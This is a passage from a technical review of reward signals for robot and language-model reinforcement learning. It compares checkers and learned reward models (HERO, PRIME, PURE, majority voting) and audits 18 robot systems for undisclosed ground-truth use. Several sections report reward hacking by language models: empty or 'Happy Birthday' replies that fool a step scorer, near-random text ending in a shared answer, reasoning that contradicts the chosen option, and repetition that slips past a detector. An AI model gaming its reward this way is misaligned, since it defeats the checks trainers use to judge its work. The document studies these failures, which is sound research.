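| VLMeg | 3–5 successful videos | None |
| Demo2Reward | 3–10 demonstrations, labelled at every step | None |

Written instructions can contain such knowledge too. VLMeg's description of the button task includes a warning that the button's post may become shorter before the button is fully pressed, and that this still counts as unfinished. To write that warning, a person has to know which near miss the model could mistake for success. Liu and colleagues also used true success rates to compare three weights for the verdict. By contrast, Gumbsch and colleagues ran every simulated episode to its full length so that an early ending could not reveal a success.

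The effect of a detector's errors depends on how often the policy really succeeds and whether it can reproduce those errors, and the experiments don't establish a single safe error rate. Classifiers with 95% accuracy were good enough for HIL-SERL, but on the square nut, accepting 1.4% of unfinished clips was associated with worse learning.

Testing a detector before training takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of failures, a person would need about 300 failed attempts with no false acceptances, and the result would hold only for the kinds of failure in that sample. Watching a few rewarded episodes during training takes much less work. If only 32% of rewarded episodes are real successes, the chance that five chosen at random include at least one false success is more than 99%.

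## Verified answers and learned reward models in language-model training

Language models learn to solve mathematics problems from the same two kinds of signal. The ground-truth success signal comes from a checker that returns 1 if the model's final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A learned reward model scores either the whole response or each reasoning step.

Checking a language model's answer takes much less effort than checking whether a robot succeeded. Someone has to supply a reference answer for each problem, but a program can then mark any number of attempts. The model can also usually solve some of the problems before this training starts, so it is more like the robot policies that began with 5% or 10% success than an untrained arm searching for a socket.

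Sparse rewards still cause a problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the responses in the group fail or all pass, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

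### HERO: four responses to one problem

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) combined a checker with a reward model in a method called HERO. They first tested both signals on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The strictest checker accepted only 10% of the correct answers, while a better one accepted 68% and no wrong ones. The reward model, with a low threshold, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. These checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, whereas the audit of simulated robot tasks found more phantom successes than silent failures.

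HERO sorts the responses by the checker's verdict and then rescales the reward-model scores s within each group:

- **Rejected responses:** r = −α + 2α(s − min s)/(max s − min s)
- **Accepted responses:** r = 1 − α + 2α(s − min s)/(max s − min s)

In the experiments, α is 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for the rest. With α = 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

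Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem. The table gives the advantage of each response under three rewards.

| Response | Checker | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage, checker only | Advantage, reward model only | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| B | Correct | 7 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| C | Wrong | 5 | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
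| D | Wrong | 1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.34 | −1.09 |

The reward model alone would discourage the correct response A and encourage the wrong response C. HERO keeps the checker's ranking and uses the reward model's scores only to separate A from B and C from D.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt and σ̄ is its running average over prompts. The main text gives w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. In the example, σ is about 2.24. If σ̄ is 2, the main text's values give a weight of about 1.65. The published formula multiplies the rewards by w, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel any factor shared by the whole group. The weight can therefore affect training only if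 the software applies it after that division or skips the division.

When the checker rejects every response in a group, the rewards differ by at most 2α (0.1 or 0.2 in the experiments), but dividing by the standard deviation still produces full-sized advantages, however small α is. The reward model alone then determines what the language model learns from that prompt. HERO can therefore learn from problems that would provide no training signal with the checker alone, but the checker can't correct the reward model's mistakes on them.

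### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on tests with easy-to-check answers and 47.1 on the other tests, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Training problems | Test problems | Checker only | Reward model only | HERO |
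|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every row and had the highest average with a second base model. The reward-model-only runs on hard and mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy-to-check tests, which suggests a copying error, so the comparison between them needs caution.

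The way HERO combines the two rewards affects its performance. A plain weighted average of them scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests, depending on the weight, and the best of these scores was only 0.4 points above the checker alone. A plain average can reward a wrong response as much as or more than a correct one, just as an unrestricted progress bonus can reward a robot's failed attempt as much as or more than a successful one.

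Training on the reward model alone eventually failed on hard-to-check problems. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. The results table still lists 79.6% on the same test for this kind of training, presumably from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

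Even the runs scored only by the reward model used ground truth indirectly. The reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, and the warm-up before reinforcement learning kept only responses with the correct final answer.

### PRIME: step rewards from outcome labels

A reward model that scores each step normally needs a label for each step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that labels for whole responses are enough if the reward has a particular form:

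R(y) = β log[π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward model is itself a language model, and π_φ(y) is the probability it assigns to response y. A fixed reference model assigns π_ref(y), and β sets the scale. Training raises R for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so R splits into a sum with one term per token:

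r_t = β log[π_φ(token t | earlier text) / π_ref(token t | earlier text)]

If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, that token earns β log 2.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this idea in PRIME, which updates the reward model throughout training. The checker marks each new batch of responses, and its verdicts enter training in three ways. They filter the problems by how often the model solved them, they label the data for the reward model, and they remain part of the policy's reward. In the simplest version, the advantage of token t is

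A_t = r_checker + r_t + r_t₊₁ + … + r_T

PRIME needed 40% as many steps as training with the checker alone to reach the same training reward. Each step took longer, at 680 seconds instead of 531, but the total time was roughly halved. In a longer run of 800 steps, PRIME's test accuracy stayed 3.7% higher.

The theory of potential-based shaping helps explain this gain. Each token's reward is the change in a potential, the learned score R of the text so far, so the rewards from token t onwards add up to R(whole response) − R(text before t). The second term is the same whichever token comes next, so on average the policy trains on the checker's verdict plus the learned score for the whole response. Cui and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts R(text before t) without adding the final score, which keeps the checker's verdict as the only goal, and it did much worse. The learned score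 therefore probably helped by changing the goal, perhaps because it separates responses to which the checker gives the same verdict.

The quality of the learned score therefore matters. When Cui and colleagues froze a reward model that had trained on 500,000 extra examples, its accuracy started high and then fell as the policy changed. Reward models that kept training on the checker's results became more accurate.

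### PURE: what a tenth of the answers adds

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether step rewards work without checking the final answer. The model that scored the steps was trained on PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps that people marked as correct or incorrect. They trained language models on about 8,000 problems using step rewards alone, verified answers alone, or both. In the combined version, a random tenth of the problems, about 800, had reference answers.

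When the algorithm added up the step rewards in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the verified answers. The scorer gave high scores to opening steps that outlined a solution, so the model learned to collect reward by writing such steps without solving the problem.

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, their sum is 1.8, and every extra planning step scored at 0.9 would raise it. Under PURE, every step up to and including the worst one has a return of −0.5, the last step has a return of 0, and extra planning steps do not increase the return.

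With this change, all three kinds of training improved the models. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Step rewards only | All answers, no step rewards | Step rewards and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

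The scores come from each run's best checkpoint and don't reflect what happened afterwards. With step rewards alone, the model began to exploit the scorer at training step 270. It replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The scorer found no error in these replies because it processes a response from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run without verified answers, but training stayed stable when a tenth of the problems had them.

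The evidence for this stability is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of the combined version's lead comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. On the other four tests, the three versions' averages are within one point of each other. The runs with step rewards alone also used half the learning rate.

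### Training without any correct answers

Some researchers replace the reference answer to each problem with the answer the model gives most often over many attempts. This method has no simple counterpart in robotics, because a program can tell whether two final answers match, but deciding whether two robot attempts ended in the same outcome already requires some kind of detector.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per problem and rewarded those that agreed with the majority answer. On two training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems matched the peak it reached when trained on true answers. On DAPO, a third and harder set, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same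 final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because the responses agreed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, by step 846 of training, gave 0 as its final answer to two science problems, one about dissolving sugar and the other about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the correct result both times, including 68.4 grams for the sugar.

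Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, and suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. The method would then still depend on ground truth to choose the checkpoint.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own confidence. All five improved accuracy at first and later reduced it. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. The two rewards for low uncertainty per token led to repetitive text. Accuracy declined more slowly with majority voting and a measure called self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings the team could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

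He and colleagues explain this as sharpening: training makes the model's favourite answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. If a share p of the responses gives the majority answer, one fully optimised round of training raises that share to

p′ = p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With λ = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that majority voting drives the most likely answer's probability to 1.

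Whether a confidence reward helps depends on how often the model's confidence matches correctness before training. He et al. used this reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct.

The number of problems also matters. With majority voting on 128 problems or fewer, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. The model drifted half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. He and colleagues suggest that it memorised answers to the small set without changing its general behaviour. They therefore consider the method safe for adapting a model to a small test set.

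### Why wrong votes can still teach

A model can get better at problems on which its majority answer was wrong, which sharpening alone does not explain. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this improvement to the way a training step combines updates from many problems. They calculated each problem's update and found that it accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to that problem. The rest comes from other problems in the batch. In one batch, the combined update made correct responses more likely on 82% of the 76 problems with a wrong majority answer.

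Wrong labels do little damage as long as they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects cancel out over a large batch. Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping correct labels at random. Flipping a share ε of the labels shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its original size (40% at ε = 0.3) but keeps its direction. When they flipped the same share by a fixed rule, rejecting the longest correct responses and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its original direction. A learned reward model also gave a measurably worse direction than the true answers, because it favoured the same kind of response on every problem.

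The same distinction applies to a robot detector, whose errors can be random or can be ones that a policy can repeat. Answering 0 to everything is a shared error of the second kind.

Wilson and colleagues found that majority voting and true answers gave updates in almost the same direction at every checkpoint they examined, but the model trained on true answers still performed better in the end. They expect voting to fail when training repeats the same problems until errors build up. An experiment by He and colleagues is a counterexample, at least over 600 steps, because the model trained on the same 32 problems throughout without collapsing.

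### When the outcome score is not enough

Training on a true outcome score alone can also fail. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a small search agent on one or a few graphics processors. The outcome score was F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. Training collapsed when F1 was the only reward, but not when the reward had several components. Without rewards for good behaviour, the agent also made far too many tool calls.

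This is the opposite of the failures with step rewards alone, but it doesn't show that auxiliary rewards can replace the outcome score. The agent also learned to exploit a reward that simply added its components, so Verma made the other rewards depend on correctness. HERO gives correctness similar priority by keeping the reward-model scores within the checker's groups.

Answer checkers also don't assess the reasoning before the final answer. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained a model on multiple-choice questions from law exams and based its reward only on the options it chose. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final choice, from 7% to 31%. After training, 23% of the correct answers followed reasoning that supported a different option. With only a few options, a model can often be right by luck, which is much less likely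 when the task is to insert a plug into a socket.

Lin and colleagues added a penalty from a second language model, which reads the reasoning and reports which options the reasoning supports. This model needs no legal knowledge because it only has to notice contradictions. Together with a change to the training questions, the penalty raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent from 45.0% to 54.4%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 58.5% to 56.4%, so comparing the models on accuracy alone would have favoured the one with worse reasoning.

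A checker can set off a collapse in accuracy. In one PURE run with verified answers and doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in an answer the checker accepted, and its accuracy collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues used a program that measures repetition to give such responses a reward of 0, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

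## How often published learned-reward systems use a ground-truth signal

Nobody appears to have counted how many learned-reward systems also depend on a ground-truth signal. The closest is the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which sorts progress models by their inputs, how they are built and how they are tested, but does not record whether the agent also received a true success signal. Hussenot and colleagues say most imitation-learning papers tune on the true reward, but give no count. In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues say all the earlier real-robot reinforcement learning they review relied on human reward supervision or hand-written rewards.

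### A sample of 18 systems

The table below covers 18 systems for robots or simulated control that train on a learned reward. Six are well-known systems from 2016 to 2024, and twelve are from 2025 or 2026. The sample is hand-picked and weighted towards robot manipulation. It omits several well-known systems, including AIRL, T-REX and VIP, so its counts are not an estimate for the whole field.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, which learns a reward from videos divided into subtasks. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STDR, which uses a vision-language model to divide the videos instead. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a progress model for long tasks such as folding a T-shirt. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) learns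 a reward from both successful and failed attempts.

The columns are the five places where ground truth can enter training. "Stored" means true rewards recorded in demonstrations, and "selection" means using true outcomes to choose settings or checkpoints. In the labels column, "demos" means ground truth was used only to choose successful demonstrations. "Not stated" means the paper doesn't give this information, a question mark means it was not checked, and a dash means the question does not apply.

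| System | Reward | Stored | Endings | Labels | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (2016) | No | No | ? | Demos | ? |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | No | No | No | Yes | ? |
| VICE (2018) | No | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| DAC (2018) | No | No | Yes | Demos | ? |
| VICE-RAQ (2019) | No | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| DrS (2024) | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| REDS (2025) | No | No | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
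| DEMO3 (2025) | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| ReWiND (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Demos | ? |
| RoboReward (2026) | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Robometer (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SOLE-R1 (2026) | No | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| STDR (2026) | Yes | No | Not stated | Demos | Yes |
| TW-CRL (2026) | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| SARM (2026) | – | – | – | Yes | ? |
| DenseReward (2026) | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? |
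| VLMeg (2026) | No | ? | ? | Demos | Yes |
| Demo2Reward (2026) | No | Yes | No | Yes | ? |
| **Total "yes"** | **5** | **2** | **3** | **13** | **4** |
| **Total "no"** | **12** | **9** | **3** | **0** | **0** |

Because of the question marks, the "yes" totals for stored rewards, endings and selection are minimums.

### Labels are the most common route

Thirteen of the 18 systems used explicit labels of success, failure, preference or progress. The other five depended on someone choosing successful demonstrations.

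REDS labels each moment of an expert recording with the number of the subtask in progress. The labels came from benchmark code for eight simulated Meta-World tasks and from people for a real robot that inserts and tightens a furniture leg. Training fits the reward model to these numbers using EPIC, a distance measure that ignores differences due to scale or potential-based shaping. During practice, the model infers the subtask from camera images alone.

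Kim and colleagues disclose the labels in their abstract, where REDS "treats these segments as ground-truth rewards". They also state that the agents never receive the simulator's subtask indicators. For the real robot, the reward model also learned from 200 attempts by an imperfect policy. In the main text, they present automatic labelling of such attempts as a way to avoid manual work, but they mention only in the appendix that they "manually modified some subtask segmentations" where the procedure had missed completed subtasks.

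Over 150 practice episodes with REDS, the average number of subtasks the robot completed rose from 1.10 to 2.45. With DrS, the average rose only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person identified the current subtask throughout practice. The comparison puts DrS at a disadvantage because the team trained the DrS reward on fixed recordings, without the practice data that DrS normally uses to correct its discriminators.

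SARM's labels address a weakness of measuring progress by frame order. Flattening a T-shirt takes much longer in some recordings than in others, so the same flattened shirt could get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues had people mark where each subtask began and ended, then gave each subtask a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the recording time. If grasping takes 10% of an average recording and flattening takes the next 40%, the label is always 0.5 when flattening ends. The team discarded recordings with missing steps or serious mistakes, so human judgements of success shaped the whole training set.

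SARM's scores then determined how much weight each part of a demonstration received in imitation learning. The resulting policy folded successfully from a flattened start 83% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary imitation. Training was supervised learning on fixed recordings, so it had no practice reward or episode ending that could supply a success signal.

TW-CRL needs outcome labels throughout practice. It starts with successful demonstrations, then sorts the agent's own attempts into successes and failures. The label for step t of a T-step attempt is w(t) after a success and −w(t) after a failure, where

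w(t) = 1 − [1 − (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1)]^t

With T = 25 and α = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, w is about 0.26 at step 5, 0.94 at step 12 and 1 at the end. Steps near the end of a failed attempt therefore get the lowest labels. If a task has no clear successful end state, the software counts an attempt as a success when its total return reaches a threshold.

Information about which of the agent's attempts succeeded complicates comparisons between methods. On a simulated pushing task, where higher scores are better, TW-CRL scored −34.9 and GAIL −99.0. GAIL does not use this information, so the gap does not come from the reward-learning method alone. Access to outcomes was not sufficient for a high score either, since SASR, which adjusts rewards according to past success rates, scored −96.8 in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

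*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a reward model without demonstrations, using good and poor attempts by a policy, but a person, a program or another model must still label the outcome of each attempt. Training propagates these labels back to earlier steps, much as a critic propagates a sparse reward. The method can also update the reward model with new attempts during practice.

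### The success term in STDR

A reader could easily miss that STDR has a success signal in its reward. Its vision-language model divides 30 expert videos per task into K stages. Two trained networks then estimate the current stage k, counted from 0, and the progress p within it. The reward is

R = 1 if the task succeeds, otherwise (k + p)/K

Neither network outputs a success signal, and Yang and colleagues do not say where that signal comes from. The likely source is the success tests that their simulators provide. The abstract mentions only the stage and progress feedback, and the results section describes STDR as "relying solely on visual input".

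The effect of the success term depends on when episodes end, which the paper does not state either. With four stages, staying at 90% of the last stage earns (3 + 0.9)/4 = 0.975 per step. If success ended the episode after a single reward of 1, staying there for two more steps would earn more than finishing. If the episode continued and every later step earned 1, finishing would be better, but only by 0.025 per step.

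On three ManiSkill tasks, agents trained on the success reward alone succeeded in at most 1% of tests, while STDR's agents succeeded in 63% to 96%, so the learned part of the reward was essential. Whether it would have been enough by itself is unknown, because the team tested versions without the stage estimate, the progress estimate or a check on the robot's grasp, but none without the success term.

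STDR was also compared with two other learned rewards, VIP and LIV, which reward the agent for making the camera image resemble a goal image. Their agents succeeded in at most about 5% of tests on the same three tasks, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether these agents also received a reward of 1 for success. If they did not, part of STDR's lead could come from the ground-truth signal. The ReWiND experiments in Meta-World avoided this problem by giving every method the same success bonus.

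### Endings and selection are easiest to leave out

Of the ways a ground-truth signal can enter training, episode endings are the least often disclosed among the systems checked in most detail. The papers on REDS and STDR describe their rewards at length but do not say whether success ends a practice episode. The documentation for the imitation library asks researchers to disclose such endings prominently.

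Liang and colleagues state in Robometer's appendix that the reward model decides when an attempt on the real robot has succeeded. The episode ends if the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Each step without a detected success receives a reward of −1 plus the model's progress score. A reader who saw only the formula could mistake the success term for ground truth.

According to the appendix, Robometer detected 18 successes in the one-stage task, all of them real. When RoboReward was used in the same role, 45 of the 51 successes it detected were false. Checking these detections required knowing the true outcomes, but that knowledge did not affect the rewards during practice.

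Some comparisons of imitation methods state that they tuned on the true reward, so their published scores depend on it. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) allowed 20 trial configurations for each algorithm, including GAIL and AIRL, and guided the search by the average return from the last five evaluations. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each configuration ten times during training and scored it by its best evaluation.

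Descriptions of new systems can be less complete. Kim and colleagues set the number of demonstrations and rounds of fine-tuning for REDS by trial and error, but do not say how they judged the trials. They do say that for VIPER, a competing reward based on video prediction, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which requires no success signal. Yang and colleagues report STDR's ManiSkill results from the best-performing checkpoints. This discloses the selection but does not show how well a checkpoint chosen without the success test would perform.

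### Older and newer systems

The sample does not clearly show that recent systems depend less on ground truth. A true success or stage signal was part of the agent's reward in one of the six older systems and in four of the eleven newer systems that use reinforcement learning. This does not establish a trend in either direction, because the difference is small and the systems were chosen deliberately.

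The source of the labels has changed more clearly. VICE and VICE-RAQ need new examples of success for every task. RoboReward, Robometer and SOLE-R1 learn from large collections of labelled attempts and can then score tasks outside those collections. Robometer's training data contain more than a million recordings, some of which continue after the task is finished, so the team examined ten from each source to find where the task ended.

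This approach spreads the labelling work over many tasks, but the limits of the labels then affect every task. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that labels from a simulator capture only what its state variables and tests represent. For example, a model trained on labels that ignore the firmness of a grasp may not score a firm grasp above a loose one.

Some recent systems also let a model decide when an episode ends. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training discards the part of each attempt after the step where a learned judge detects success. The researchers tested possible judges on about 10,000 attempts with true success labels from each of four LIBERO task suites. If they used the results to choose a judge, ground truth affected training through that choice, although no agent received it.

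*RMTL* (2026) states that its environment provides no task reward and that a frozen vision-language model computes the reward from images. This rules out ground truth in the reward, but it doesn't establish whether ground truth was used to end episodes or choose settings.

### Good engineering or an overstated result

A laboratory that already has a reliable success check has little reason to withhold it from the agent. ReWiND's supervisor was already present, and checking success in a simulator takes almost no extra work. Even Hussenot and colleagues, who object to tuning on a hidden reward, accept that a program or a person can sometimes supply a success signal when no step-by-step reward exists. Using that signal in training does not make the policy any worse for someone who wants a working robot.

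The complaint is about what readers can conclude from the result about the learned reward. They may want to use the method on a task that has no success test, and Hussenot and colleagues warn that tuning on the true return can lead researchers to significantly overestimate how well a method would do there. A success signal in the reward could cause a larger overestimate, because it affects what the agent learns as well as which agent the researchers keep. Zhang and colleagues add that a better policy alone does not prove that a progress reward is faithful, since exploration, resets and the policy's design also affect the outcome.

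Hussenot and colleagues propose that researchers tune a method using only the information its users will have. Applying this rule to all of training resolves much of the disagreement. ReWiND's real-robot results are a fair guide for a laboratory with a supervisor, but not for a robot that practises unattended. STDR's policies learned in simulators, where a success test was available. On the real robot, Yang and colleagues used the model only to score recorded videos. Training a policy there would require a new source for the reward of 1 for success.
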